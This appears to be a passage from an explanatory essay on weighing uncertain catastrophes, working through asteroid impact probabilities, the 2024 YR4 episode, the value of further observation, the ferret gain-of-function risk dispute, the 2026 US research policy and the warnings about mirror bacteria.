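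Surveys can show that known asteroids will miss Earth, though they don't change how often asteroids hit. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and none of those is on course to hit us in the next century. On the 2002 formula, the chance of such an impact in a century was about 1 in 1,800 before the surveys. If astronomers have found 95% of these asteroids, the remaining risk comes almost entirely from the undiscovered 5%, and the chance is now about 1 in 36,000.

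The search for smaller asteroids is much less complete. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but it has found fewer than half. In ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026), Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society blames a lack of sufficiently sensitive telescopes.

### The Palermo scale

Astronomers often find an asteroid with some small chance of hitting the Earth, and they need a way to decide which ones deserve telescope time. Chesley and colleagues proposed comparing each asteroid with the background risk, meaning the chance that any object at least as energetic will hit before the same date:

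Palermo value = log₁₀ [ probability of impact ÷ (background impacts per year × years until the date) ]

A value of 0 means that the asteroid is as threatening as the background, −2 means a hundredth as threatening, and +1 means ten times as threatening.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 is about 60 metres across and would have hit the Earth at 17 kilometres per second, with an energy of about 10 megatons. The 2002 formula gives 0.0047 background impacts a year at that energy. On 18 February 2025, NASA put the probability of impact at 3.1%, with 7.8 years to go:

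log₁₀ [ 0.031 ÷ (0.0047 × 7.8) ] ≈ log₁₀ 0.84 ≈ −0.08

By this measure the asteroid was slightly less threatening than the background. With Farnocchia's interval of 5,000 years, the background would be 0.0002 impacts a year and the Palermo value would be +1.3, meaning a risk about twenty times the background. Chesley and colleagues thought that anything above 0 should certainly come to the public's attention, so the choice of base rate could determine whether an asteroid exceeds that threshold.

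The scale also measures how unusual a danger is rather than how much harm to expect. Chesley and colleagues estimate expected harm by multiplying the probability of an impact by its energy. When its risk peaked, 2024 YR4 had an expected energy of about 0.3 megatons.

### The agreed triggers

Two international groups handle asteroid threats. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks asteroids and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings space agencies together to plan a response. They agreed on three triggers in February 2017 and presented them to a United Nations subcommittee that month, in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017):

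| Action | Probability of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
| Prepare on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| Start planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |

SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* calls the 1% figure a compromise between alarming people too much and warning them too late. The threshold for preparing on the ground is higher because planners need to know roughly where the asteroid might land. The threshold for planning a space mission is lower because missions take many years, and planning one is cheap compared with launching it.

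Buffon and Borel proposed thresholds below which people could ignore a risk, but astronomers keep tracking an asteroid that is below all of these triggers. Because the groups set the numbers in advance, nobody has to argue about whether a particular asteroid is alarming enough to mention.

Oddly, above the minimum size, the triggers don't depend on how much damage an asteroid could do. A 60-metre asteroid with a 1.1% chance of impact requires a warning, but a one-kilometre asteroid with a 0.5% chance doesn't, although its expected impact energy is about 2,000 times greater. Astronomers would probably warn people about the larger one anyway, and Borzych describes the mission-planning thresholds as guidance rather than orders. A better rule would set a lower probability threshold for larger asteroids.

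### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. The asteroid was already moving away, and astronomers had to predict where it would be eight years later from a few days of observations. These are NASA's estimates of the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032:

| Date | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
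| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | Automatic systems noticed a possible impact |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | |
| 27 January | 1% | Three centres agreed that it had crossed the threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN sent its first real warning to the UN |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The probability peaked |
| 19 February | 1.5% | |
| 20 February | 0.28% | |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gave the all-clear |

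Three centres, one at NASA and two in Italy, calculated the probability separately. They compared their choices of data but used their own methods, and when the probability peaked, their estimates were 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. This is a good check on mistakes in the calculations but a weaker one on the data, because all three used the same telescope observations. The arrangement also protected against accidents. When wildfires forced most of NASA's team to evacuate in January, Farnocchia kept working from his home in Idaho.

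By late January the asteroid had met the criteria for planning a space mission, since astronomers thought it was 40 to 90 metres across. On 4 February, Farnocchia told IAWN that the impact probability would probably fall below 0.1% but could rise above 20% in the worst case. SMPAG met on 5 February and decided it was too early to recommend a mission. It planned to reconsider in late April or early May, when the asteroid was due to fade from view.

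IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gives the last estimate of the impact probability as 1 in 26,000. On Farnocchia's base rate, the chance that some other asteroid of that size would hit before the same date was about 1 in 640, about forty times higher, so undiscovered asteroids were by then the greater concern.

When 2024 YR4 faded from view in 2025, it still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon on the same day in 2032. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) estimates that such a collision would have released about 6.5 megatons of energy and left a crater about a kilometre wide. Ground-based telescopes couldn't see the asteroid again until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope found it in February 2026. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculate that it will pass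 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. They also rule out any impact with the Earth in the next hundred years.

### Why the probability rose first

Many people asked why the probability kept changing when the asteroid's path stayed the same. The probability depended on the range of paths that fitted the observations, and that range kept changing.

In a simplified example, the asteroid could be anywhere along a line a million kilometres long when it reaches the Earth's orbit, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide and lies on the line, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. Better observations then shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%, because the Earth now covers a larger share of the line. If the line later shrinks so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls to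 zero.

The average of the possible later estimates equals the current estimate, so the fact that the probability may rise doesn't mean it should be higher already. Suppose the next observation will rule out one half of the 400,000-kilometre line. There is an even chance that the Earth is in the half that remains, which would double the probability to 6.4%, and an even chance that it isn't, which would reduce the probability to zero. The average of these two outcomes is 3.2%, the same as the current estimate.

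The same reasoning limits how often a probability should rise. If an asteroid has a 1% chance of impact, the chance that the estimate will ever reach 3.1% is at most about one in three. This limit can expose an inconsistent forecast. According to Borzych, Farnocchia's simulations in mid-January gave a 70% chance that the probability would pass 1%. That makes sense only if the probability was already at least 0.7%. NASA's figure was still about 0.5% about a week later, while the other two centres had 0.89% and 0.99%. So either NASA's figure was a little too low or the 70% was too high.

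A false alarm isn't evidence of a bad estimate. If astronomers' figures are right, about 99 out of every 100 asteroids that reach a 1% chance of hitting Earth will miss. Apophis, which is much larger than 2024 YR4, reached 2.7% in 2004 before astronomers ruled out that impact. If the peak figures for both asteroids were correct, there was a 94% chance that both would miss. Farnocchia expects an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 to reach 1% only about once in fifty years, so it would take centuries to test the estimates properly.

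### What it is worth to look first

An asteroid is a good way to see how to calculate the value of information. Suppose an asteroid might hit in eight years and would do $100 billion of damage. A mission to deflect it costs $1 billion and is less likely to work the later it leaves. The numbers are invented, but they are of a realistic size:

- A mission launched now has an 80% chance of working.
- For $20 million, large telescopes can establish whether the asteroid is on course. The delay reduces the mission's chance of working to 70%.
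- In three years the asteroid will come back into view and ordinary telescopes will settle the question at no extra cost, but by then a mission has only a 40% chance of working.

If *p* is the probability of impact, the expected costs in billions of dollars are:

launch now: 1 + *p* × 20

wait three years: *p* × (1 + 60)

pay for observations: 0.02 + *p* × (1 + 30)

Launching now means paying for the mission even if the asteroid would have missed Earth. Under the other two options, the mission launches only if the asteroid turns out to be on course to hit.

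| | *p* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = 2% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | $10 million | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Launch now | $1,002 million | $1.4 billion | $5 billion |
| Wait three years | $6 million | $1.22 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Pay for observations first | $23 million | $0.64 billion | $6.22 billion |

At a 2% chance of impact, it is best to pay for observations, because 98% of the time they save the cost of an unnecessary mission. Free observations would reduce the expected cost from $1.22 billion, for the best choice without them, to $0.62 billion, so they are worth up to $600 million. At 1 in 10,000 it is better to wait, and at 20% it is better to launch immediately, because the delay would reduce the mission's chance of success too much. Paying for observations becomes better than waiting at about 1 in 1,500, and an immediate launch becomes better than observations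 at about 9%.

These cutoffs depend on the invented numbers, but they show why it makes sense to act in stages. A probability too small to justify an expensive step can still justify a cheap one, and the cheap step often makes the expensive one unnecessary.

In February 2025, the European Space Agency asked whether NASA's Lucy spacecraft could photograph the asteroid 2024 YR4. Borzych reports that this might have made the orbit ten times more precise, at significant risk and cost. Nobody made a formal request, because telescopes on the ground could achieve the same precision within a month, and an observation is worth less when people will soon have the same information anyway.

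SMPAG's decision to wait looks right by the same reasoning, since most of the useful observations would arrive within three months. Less reassuringly, waiting also gave up little because a mission couldn't have been ready in time anyway. A later NASA study found that a spacecraft could in theory have left in December 2025 to inspect the asteroid and perhaps deflect it, but Brent Barbee, who led the study, said that current technology didn't allow a mission at such short notice.

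### Deflection and its costs

NASA has shown that a deflection can work. In September 2022 it deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Each orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the crash shortened that by about 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. According to ABC News, a later analysis found that the crash had also altered the pair's path around the Sun.

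DART changed the asteroid's speed by only a few millimetres per second, so early warning matters. A change of one centimetre per second moves an asteroid about 3,000 kilometres in ten years, and the resulting change in its orbit can roughly triple that distance. Since the Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, a small push can be enough a decade before impact, but a push only a year before must be much larger. DART also tested only one asteroid, whose orbit astronomers knew well, and another might respond differently or break up.

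DART cost about $325 million. In 2022, NASA committed a total of $1.2 billion to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat, which makes it better at finding dark ones. NASA plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027.

Borzych reports that NEO Surveyor and the new Vera Rubin Observatory should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers can now. Many will be small and fade quickly. de Wit and colleagues considered an imaginary twin of 2024 YR4 that was only 10 metres wide. It would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February 2025, while its chance of hitting the Earth was still above 1%, and only the James Webb telescope could have settled whether it would hit. A programme that pays for discoveries but not for follow-up observations will produce many warnings that nobody can resolve.

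### Pushing an asteroid the wrong way

Rethink Priorities' example of a stolen missile is a version of an older worry. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Many more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so an attacker would have many to choose from. They supported searching for asteroids but opposed building a deflection system before there was a specific need for one.

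Their argument is stronger now that the surveys have succeeded. Before the surveys, a permanent system that could stop every kilometre-sized asteroid would have removed a risk of about 1 in 1,800 a century. On the figures above, it would now remove only about 1 in 36,000. The world would be safer without the system if the chance of somebody misusing it to cause an equally large impact were higher than 1 in 36,000 a century.

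Something like DART would be difficult to use as a weapon, though. One rough push can make an asteroid miss the Earth, but hitting a chosen country would take years of precise steering in view of astronomers everywhere. A government with nuclear missiles already has a faster way to destroy a city. Nuclear explosions could push asteroids much harder, which makes them more worrying, but *TTX5 reference sheet*, a briefing for a planetary-defence exercise, notes that nobody has tested them for this purpose and that treaties restrict them.

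A failed deflection made in good faith may be the more realistic danger. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) describes the asteroid's possible impact sites as a strip running from the eastern Pacific across South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. A push that was too weak could have moved the impact from the ocean to a crowded city, and the country that launched the mission would have been held responsible. Governments therefore have good reason to plan missions together, and to make sure an asteroid is on course to hit Earth before trying to move it.

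### Dangers nobody can watch approaching

Astronomers can observe an asteroid before deciding whether to act because it follows the same path whether or not anyone is watching, and because the evidence about it usually improves while there is still time to act. Neither is true of every catastrophe. A person planning an attack can change the plan after noticing that someone is watching. Telescopes couldn't have shown whether a particle collider could make strangelets that destroy the Earth, and the most direct test was to turn the collider on.

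A trigger at 1% is also useful only if the estimate reaches 1% before the harm occurs. Some dangers may still look like one in a million the day before they happen, and this is true even of some asteroids. The one that exploded over Chelyabinsk came from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground couldn't see it, so nobody detected it before it entered the atmosphere.

In the invented example, if nobody could observe the asteroid, the only choices would be to launch now or never act, and launching would be worthwhile only above a probability of 1.25%. At 0.5%, people who can't pay for observations should accept the risk, because their expected loss of $500 million is less than the cost of a mission. People who can pay for observations face an expected cost of $175 million.

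## Biosecurity: deciding without a record of past cases

An official preparing for the next flu pandemic can study earlier ones. They began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or about once every 30 years, so the chance of another starting in any given year is roughly 3%. Past pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's population and killed from a few hundred thousand people in 2009 to tens of millions in 1918.

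There is no record of past cases for viruses that scientists have deliberately made more transmissible, or for "mirror life", a kind of organism that nobody has yet built. Specialists have described how each could cause a catastrophe. Their published probabilities for the altered viruses differ by a factor of billions, and there is no agreed probability for mirror life.

The record of natural pandemics may also include some that began in laboratories. Some researchers think the 1977 flu epidemic began with a laboratory accident, and people still dispute where Covid-19 came from. If either began in a laboratory, natural pandemics are slightly rarer than the record suggests, and laboratories have a worse safety record than their defenders claim.

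### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 bird flu has killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passes from one person to another. Around 2011, researchers at two laboratories altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which serve as a stand-in for people in flu research. The researchers wanted to know which genetic changes to look for in wild viruses. Critics call such work "gain-of-function" research, a loose term that also covers many harmless experiments.

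An American advisory board asked the researchers to delay publication because it feared that someone could use the details to make a weapon. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, flu researchers then announced a 60-day pause on such experiments in early 2012, but it lasted more than eight months. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. About 18 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, may have fallen under the funding pause.

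That December, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, defended the pause and multiplied out the steps by which such a virus could cause a pandemic:

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory worker catches the virus | 0.2% per laboratory-year | 4 infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years in the United States |
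| The infection spreads around the world | 5–60% | Computer models |
| People catch it | 24–38% of the world | Past flu pandemics |
| Those people die | 1–60% | Confirmed H5N1 cases for the top figure, a much milder virus for the bottom one |

The first two steps give a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and they put the expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year.

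The figure of 2 million looks like a slip. Multiplying 24% of 7 billion people by 1% gives about 17 million deaths, and the expected toll of 2,000 makes sense only with a number of that size. The error doesn't affect Lipsitch and Inglesby's conclusion. They offered the calculation as an illustration and invited others to challenge it.

### Once in 33 billion years

Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, who led one of the two ferret teams, accepted the invitation. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he used a similar chain and concluded that an infection from his laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years.

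It is easiest to compare the two estimates per worker. Lipsitch and Inglesby had a second set of data, from American government laboratories that recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every 100 people working full-time for a year. With the same 5–60% chance of spread, that makes the risk of a pandemic 0.05–0.6% per worker per year. Fouchier's equivalent is at most one in 330 billion. The difference is a factor of about two billion, and it comes from seven inputs:

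| What Fouchier changed | How much it lowers the risk |
|---|---|
| Starting infection rate of under 1 in 70,000 per worker per year, instead of 1 in 100 | 700 times |
| Sealed cabinets, extra training and working in pairs | 10 times |
| Vaccinating the workers | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after a suspected exposure | 5 times |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 times |
| Quarantine | 100 times |
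| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 times |

Per laboratory the gap is smaller, at about 40 million, because Lipsitch and Inglesby's other data set has a lower infection rate.

Fouchier based his starting rate on the absence of viral infections in the American reports. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) that seeing no cases doesn't make the rate zero. A standard rule puts the highest rate consistent with no cases at three divided by the number of years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is about 0.15%, hardly lower than their original 0.2%. Fouchier's 70,000 worker-years also include everyone allowed to enter a laboratory, however little time they spent there.

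Three of the other inputs are mostly guesses. Fouchier says nobody knows how much his laboratory's equipment and training reduce infections, and assumes a factor of 10. He bases the factor for quarantine on the number of people a worker would meet, which he assumes would fall from about 100 to one or none. This is reasonable if the worker is actually in quarantine. Lipsitch and Inglesby think vaccines and drugs together would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than the 100 times Fouchier assumes. They also say he counts some protection twice, since many of the workers in the original data had already been vaccinated or treated.

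The more basic problem is that several of these protections can fail together. Drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices that a worker may have caught the virus. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the measures that depend on noticing can't together reduce the risk more than tenfold, however well each one works. Fouchier multiplied the protections' effects as if they were independent. The same mistake makes a nuclear plant with several generators look safe when one wave could flood them all.

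A laboratory's safety cabinets also can't protect people elsewhere if dangerous material is sent out by mistake. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported three incidents in which staff sent such material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless or didn't know what it contained.

Fouchier's figure is therefore not credible as an overall probability. If his argument has only a one in 1,000 chance of being seriously wrong, and the true risk would then be one in 10,000 a year, the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, the overall risk is at least one in 10 million a year. That is more than 3,000 times his figure.

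But Lipsitch and Inglesby's numbers are probably too high for a laboratory like his. The infections they counted were bacterial, most flu experiments take place in better-protected laboratories than the average one in their data, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. Lipsitch and Inglesby listed several of these weaknesses. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, reached a third estimate that falls between the two. He multiplied a 0.03% chance that an infection reaches the community by a 10% chance that it then spreads worldwide, and got three in 100,000.

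Fouchier (2015) answered that inspectors had approved his laboratory, and that many of the objections apply equally to work on natural pathogens. The second point is true of accident rates. But a natural virus that spreads poorly between people will usually die out if it escapes, and one that spreads well has often already left many people immune. An altered virus could spread well in a population with no immunity to it.

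### What the experiments would have to achieve

Fouchier also argued that the next pandemic is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. He is right even on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, since the natural risk is about 3% a year and the risk from one laboratory is at most 0.1%. However, the relevant comparison is between the pandemics this research could prevent and those it could cause. If natural and accidental pandemics are equally bad, a laboratory that adds a risk of 0.01–0.1% a year offsets it only if its findings reduce the natural risk by 0.3–3% of its current level.

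A useful discovery could easily do that, but Lipsitch and Inglesby doubt that these experiments have. They saw no sign that the ferret results had changed any country's plans for an H5N1 pandemic, and some countries had been stockpiling vaccine before the results. CDC scientists did use the results to decide which wild viruses to worry about, and sent teams to Cambodia partly because of the findings. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that nobody can tell whether the results improved those decisions, because no one has ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance.

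They also found a problem with Fouchier's defence that viruses adapted to ferrets were probably less dangerous to people. If he is right, the research has less benefit as well as less risk. Suppose only a quarter of the viruses made this way would spread and kill in people. The risk falls to a quarter of the original estimate, which is still very high, but officials who used the findings to identify dangerous wild viruses would pick the wrong one at least three times out of four.

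Paying for these experiments also leaves less money for other flu research. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that the experiments should be compared with whatever else the same money could buy, such as better vaccines or more monitoring of animals. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had based a similar argument on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people drawn up after the Second World War. They read the code as allowing an experiment that endangers life only if its benefits are large enough and no safer method could produce them. People outside the laboratory never agreed to take part in a flu experiment, so it is fair to apply a standard at least as strict to the risks they face.

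### The Gryphon assessment and the American rules

During the pause, the NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits independently. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon estimated in 2016 that such research in the United States had a 0.002–0.1% chance each year of accidentally causing a global pandemic. The firm thought deliberate misuse was about as serious a danger as accidents. Doubling the accident estimate to include misuse, then multiplying by four because perhaps three-quarters of the research happens in other countries, gives a worldwide risk of 0.016–0.8% a year.

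Gryphon's range covers a whole country, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.01–0.1% is for a single laboratory, so Gryphon clearly estimated a lower risk than they did. But even its lowest figure is hundreds of thousands of times higher than Fouchier's for his laboratory. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, two of Gryphon's staff, later called for more research on how laboratory accidents happen. This research seems an obvious thing to fund, because researchers can study how often workers make mistakes without anyone handling a dangerous virus, and the accident rate is one of the inputs on which the two sides disagree most.

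In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause and added a review for grants that might make a virus more dangerous. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* notes that the new rules covered pathogens "likely" to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and that officials had approved new experiments without telling the public. According to Reason (2025), the review panel considered only a handful of experiments and let nearly all proceed unchanged. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, but the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect.

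An executive order in May 2025 then told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain countries and suspend it elsewhere. On 20 July 2026 the White House issued a permanent replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven results, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or reviving an extinct one. Research that might produce them needs approval from a single new review body outside the agency funding the work. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

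The ban applies to an early step in the chain, the creation of a more dangerous agent, and requires only that serious harm "could" follow. An official can therefore enforce it without relying on anyone's estimate of the chance of a pandemic or deciding between Fouchier and his critics. The drawback is that the rule treats a well-protected laboratory the same as a careless one.

The policy brings probability back in through its definition of "potential". Research has the potential for one of the listed results only if experts would expect that result with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes anything "technically possible, but highly unlikely". This sensibly keeps reviewers from pursuing far-fetched worries, but the policy doesn't specify how unlikely a result must be to be excluded. Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of producing a pandemic virus, and the laboratory would then face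 the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's risks. If a pandemic would kill 17 million people, the experiment's expected death toll would be 17 a year, and it might not be reviewed.

Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter rules for years, said the new policy could be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to scare people away from all infectious disease research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, includes both comments and adds that officials had suspended 40 projects since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd target for a rule about pandemics. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that the ban will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

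In July the government gave itself 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days, until mid-November, to issue detailed guidance. Suspended projects were to stay suspended until both existed. The policy doesn't cover privately funded research, and extending it to do so would require a new law.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed parts and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because every part would have to change at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

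In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned of the risks of creating mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. Its 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and several people who had worked towards mirror bacteria themselves. They recommended that nobody create a mirror organism without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders not support anyone who tries. They thought the ability to build one was at least a decade away.

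They could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Other organisms control bacteria largely by recognising the shapes of their molecules, and the shapes in mirror bacteria would be mirror images of the usual ones. Immune systems might therefore respond too weakly to stop an infection, and the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might not attack them.

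The steps in this chain have very different kinds of support:

| Step | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Immune systems respond weakly to mirror molecules | Experiments with some individual molecules | Shown in an experiment |
| They also respond weakly to a whole mirror bacterium | Inferred from the molecules | Supported by analogy |
| The bacterium infects many different species | Inferred from ordinary bacteria, which often enter the body and normally die there | Supported by analogy |
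| It survives and spreads outdoors | Inferred from ordinary bacteria and invasive species | Supported by analogy |
| Nobody can stop it | A judgement about how hard it would be to treat whole ecosystems | Supported by analogy |

The whole story is only as well supported as its weakest step, which rests on analogy. That is much better support than the mugger's story has, and much worse than the support for an asteroid's orbit. The most doubtful step is probably the spread outdoors. The paper acknowledges that mirror bacteria would find much of the food in nature harder to use, and argues only that having fewer enemies might make up for it.

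They are open about how far they are extrapolating. They call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and give no probability for any step. Anyone who wanted an overall probability would have to guess one for each of the five steps, and the result would reflect those guesses more than evidence about bacteria.

### Changing their minds

Most of the authors say they began as sceptics. Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had worked towards mirror cells, had assumed that an immune system would find some way to detect any invader. Immunologists knew how much detection depends on molecular shape, but they had not considered mirror cells, which they thought of as science fiction. Researchers recognised the danger only when people from the two fields discussed it together. A group with experts on every step of a causal chain can find a hazard that each of them would have missed alone, and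 can also recognise when a supposed hazard rests on an error.

Their change of mind is evidence, because people don't often argue for banning something they wanted to build. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes Adamala saying she could list what was needed to make a mirror cell, so she wasn't giving up a project she thought was impossible. But the evidence is weaker than if 38 people had changed their minds independently. The signatories worked together for a year or more and relied on the same analysis, and anyone it didn't persuade wouldn't have signed.

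The scientists who argued against creating mirror bacteria also gave up less than it seems. Individual mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which could make them useful as medicines, and the scientists want research on them to continue. Mirror bacteria might be a convenient way to manufacture these molecules, but chemists can make them by other means.

### Critics and restrictions

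The synthetic biologist John Glass said in 2025 that pretty much everyone agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) adds, in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. Much of the disagreement is about how early to stop. Glass and his co-authors recommended restricting mirror organisms and a few of the components needed to make one. Each restriction on a component makes a mirror organism harder to create, but also affects scientists who want that component for something else.

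The biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a living mirror organism was still far from feasible, and that fear of one shouldn't stop research on the molecules. This is a good objection to broad restrictions, but it is less persuasive against a ban on the organism, because if nobody can build one for decades, the ban would do almost no harm in the meantime. A critic could still worry that a narrow ban would expand, as the American rules on dangerous viruses did when they came to include tuberculosis.

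Scientists discussed the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and at the University of Manchester that September. A UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. The American policy of July 2026 included the "creation of mirror organisms" in its ban on federal funding. As of September 2026, no government had prohibited the work by law, and scientists still disagreed about whether it was time for such a law.

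The strongest official restriction came roughly nineteen months after the warning, which is fast for a hazard that doesn't exist yet. But the warning only partly explains the policy, which mentions mirror organisms only in a footnote. The government was writing the rest anyway because of the much older argument about viruses.

### Why the cheaper restriction was easier

The dispute over flu experiments went on for more than a decade, even though several probability estimates had been published. Most of the specialists involved in the warning about mirror life soon agreed on the main recommendation without any published estimate. Two cases are too few to be sure why agreement came faster on mirror life, but any plausible explanation depends largely on what would be lost by holding back the research.

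A pause on flu experiments interrupts existing projects, careers and laboratories, while a ban on mirror organisms would disrupt less because nobody has made one. Suppose the ban costs the world $100 million a year in lost benefits, and people are willing to pay $1 million to save a life. To be worthwhile, the ban must save more than 100 lives a year in expectation. With 8 billion lives at stake, that means lowering the annual risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than one in 80 million. If an industry grew up around mirror bacteria and a ban cost $100 billion a year, the risk reduction would have to be a thousand times larger, or one in 80,000.

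People who disagree about a probability can still agree on a choice if their estimates all fall on the same side of the break-even point. If a ban on mirror organisms would give up little, someone who thinks the annual risk will be one in 1,000 and someone who thinks it will be one in a million should both support it. If the ban would give up a lot, they would disagree and would have to work out who was right. Fouchier and his critics faced this problem because their estimates fell on either side of almost any break-even point.

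A very low break-even point is also a reason for suspicion, since Pascal's mugging has one too, because the mugger asks for only five dollars. The argument about mirror life is less suspect because experiments support one of its steps, familiar biology supports the others by analogy, and there is no comparable story in which refusing to build mirror bacteria destroys the world. However, the argument only partly meets Shue's condition that scientists understand the mechanism well.

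Irreversibility strengthens the case for a ban. If someone builds mirror bacteria and they turn out to be dangerous, nobody could remove them from the soil and the sea, whereas even a terrible flu pandemic would end. Governments can lift the ban if later evidence shows that mirror bacteria are harmless, and the world will have lost a few years of modest benefits.

It also helped that the recommendation came from the people best placed to object to it. Fouchier, by contrast, was openly defending his own field. His critics weren't neutral either, since they had already argued publicly for safer alternatives, and nobody should decide the matter by asking who had a stake. But a funder has little reason to keep funding an experiment when both the specialists and the people who wanted to do it advise against it.

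A funding ban in one country would not stop a private laboratory or another government from doing the work. If one did, the ban would only have delayed the danger. Delay is still useful if people use the time to agree on wider rules. The goal was to make anyone who tried face several difficult and expensive steps, which seems more realistic than making the work impossible.

### Tests that could create the danger

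Astronomers can safely study an asteroid before deciding what to do about it, but the only conclusive way to learn whether mirror life could spread and kill would be to make it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that mirror bacteria are as dangerous as feared, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that they would escape if someone built some to find out. The test would then have a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, and the test would only show whether the world could enjoy some fairly modest benefits. Both probabilities are invented, but even if they are far too high, the test does not look worth the risk.

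They also leave out that a laboratory whose test showed the bacteria to be dangerous would then have a dangerous organism and know how to make more. The authors considered building in weaknesses so that the bacteria could survive only in a laboratory, but concluded that this wouldn't be secure. The bacteria might evolve to overcome the safeguards, someone could remove them, or another group could copy the work without them.

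The ferret experiments had the same drawback. Their defenders said the most valuable result was proof that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals with only a few changes, and nobody could have proved that without making such a virus. But Peter Palese, a prominent flu researcher, pointed out that ferrets aren't people, so even after making the virus, researchers still didn't know whether H5N1 could spread efficiently between humans.

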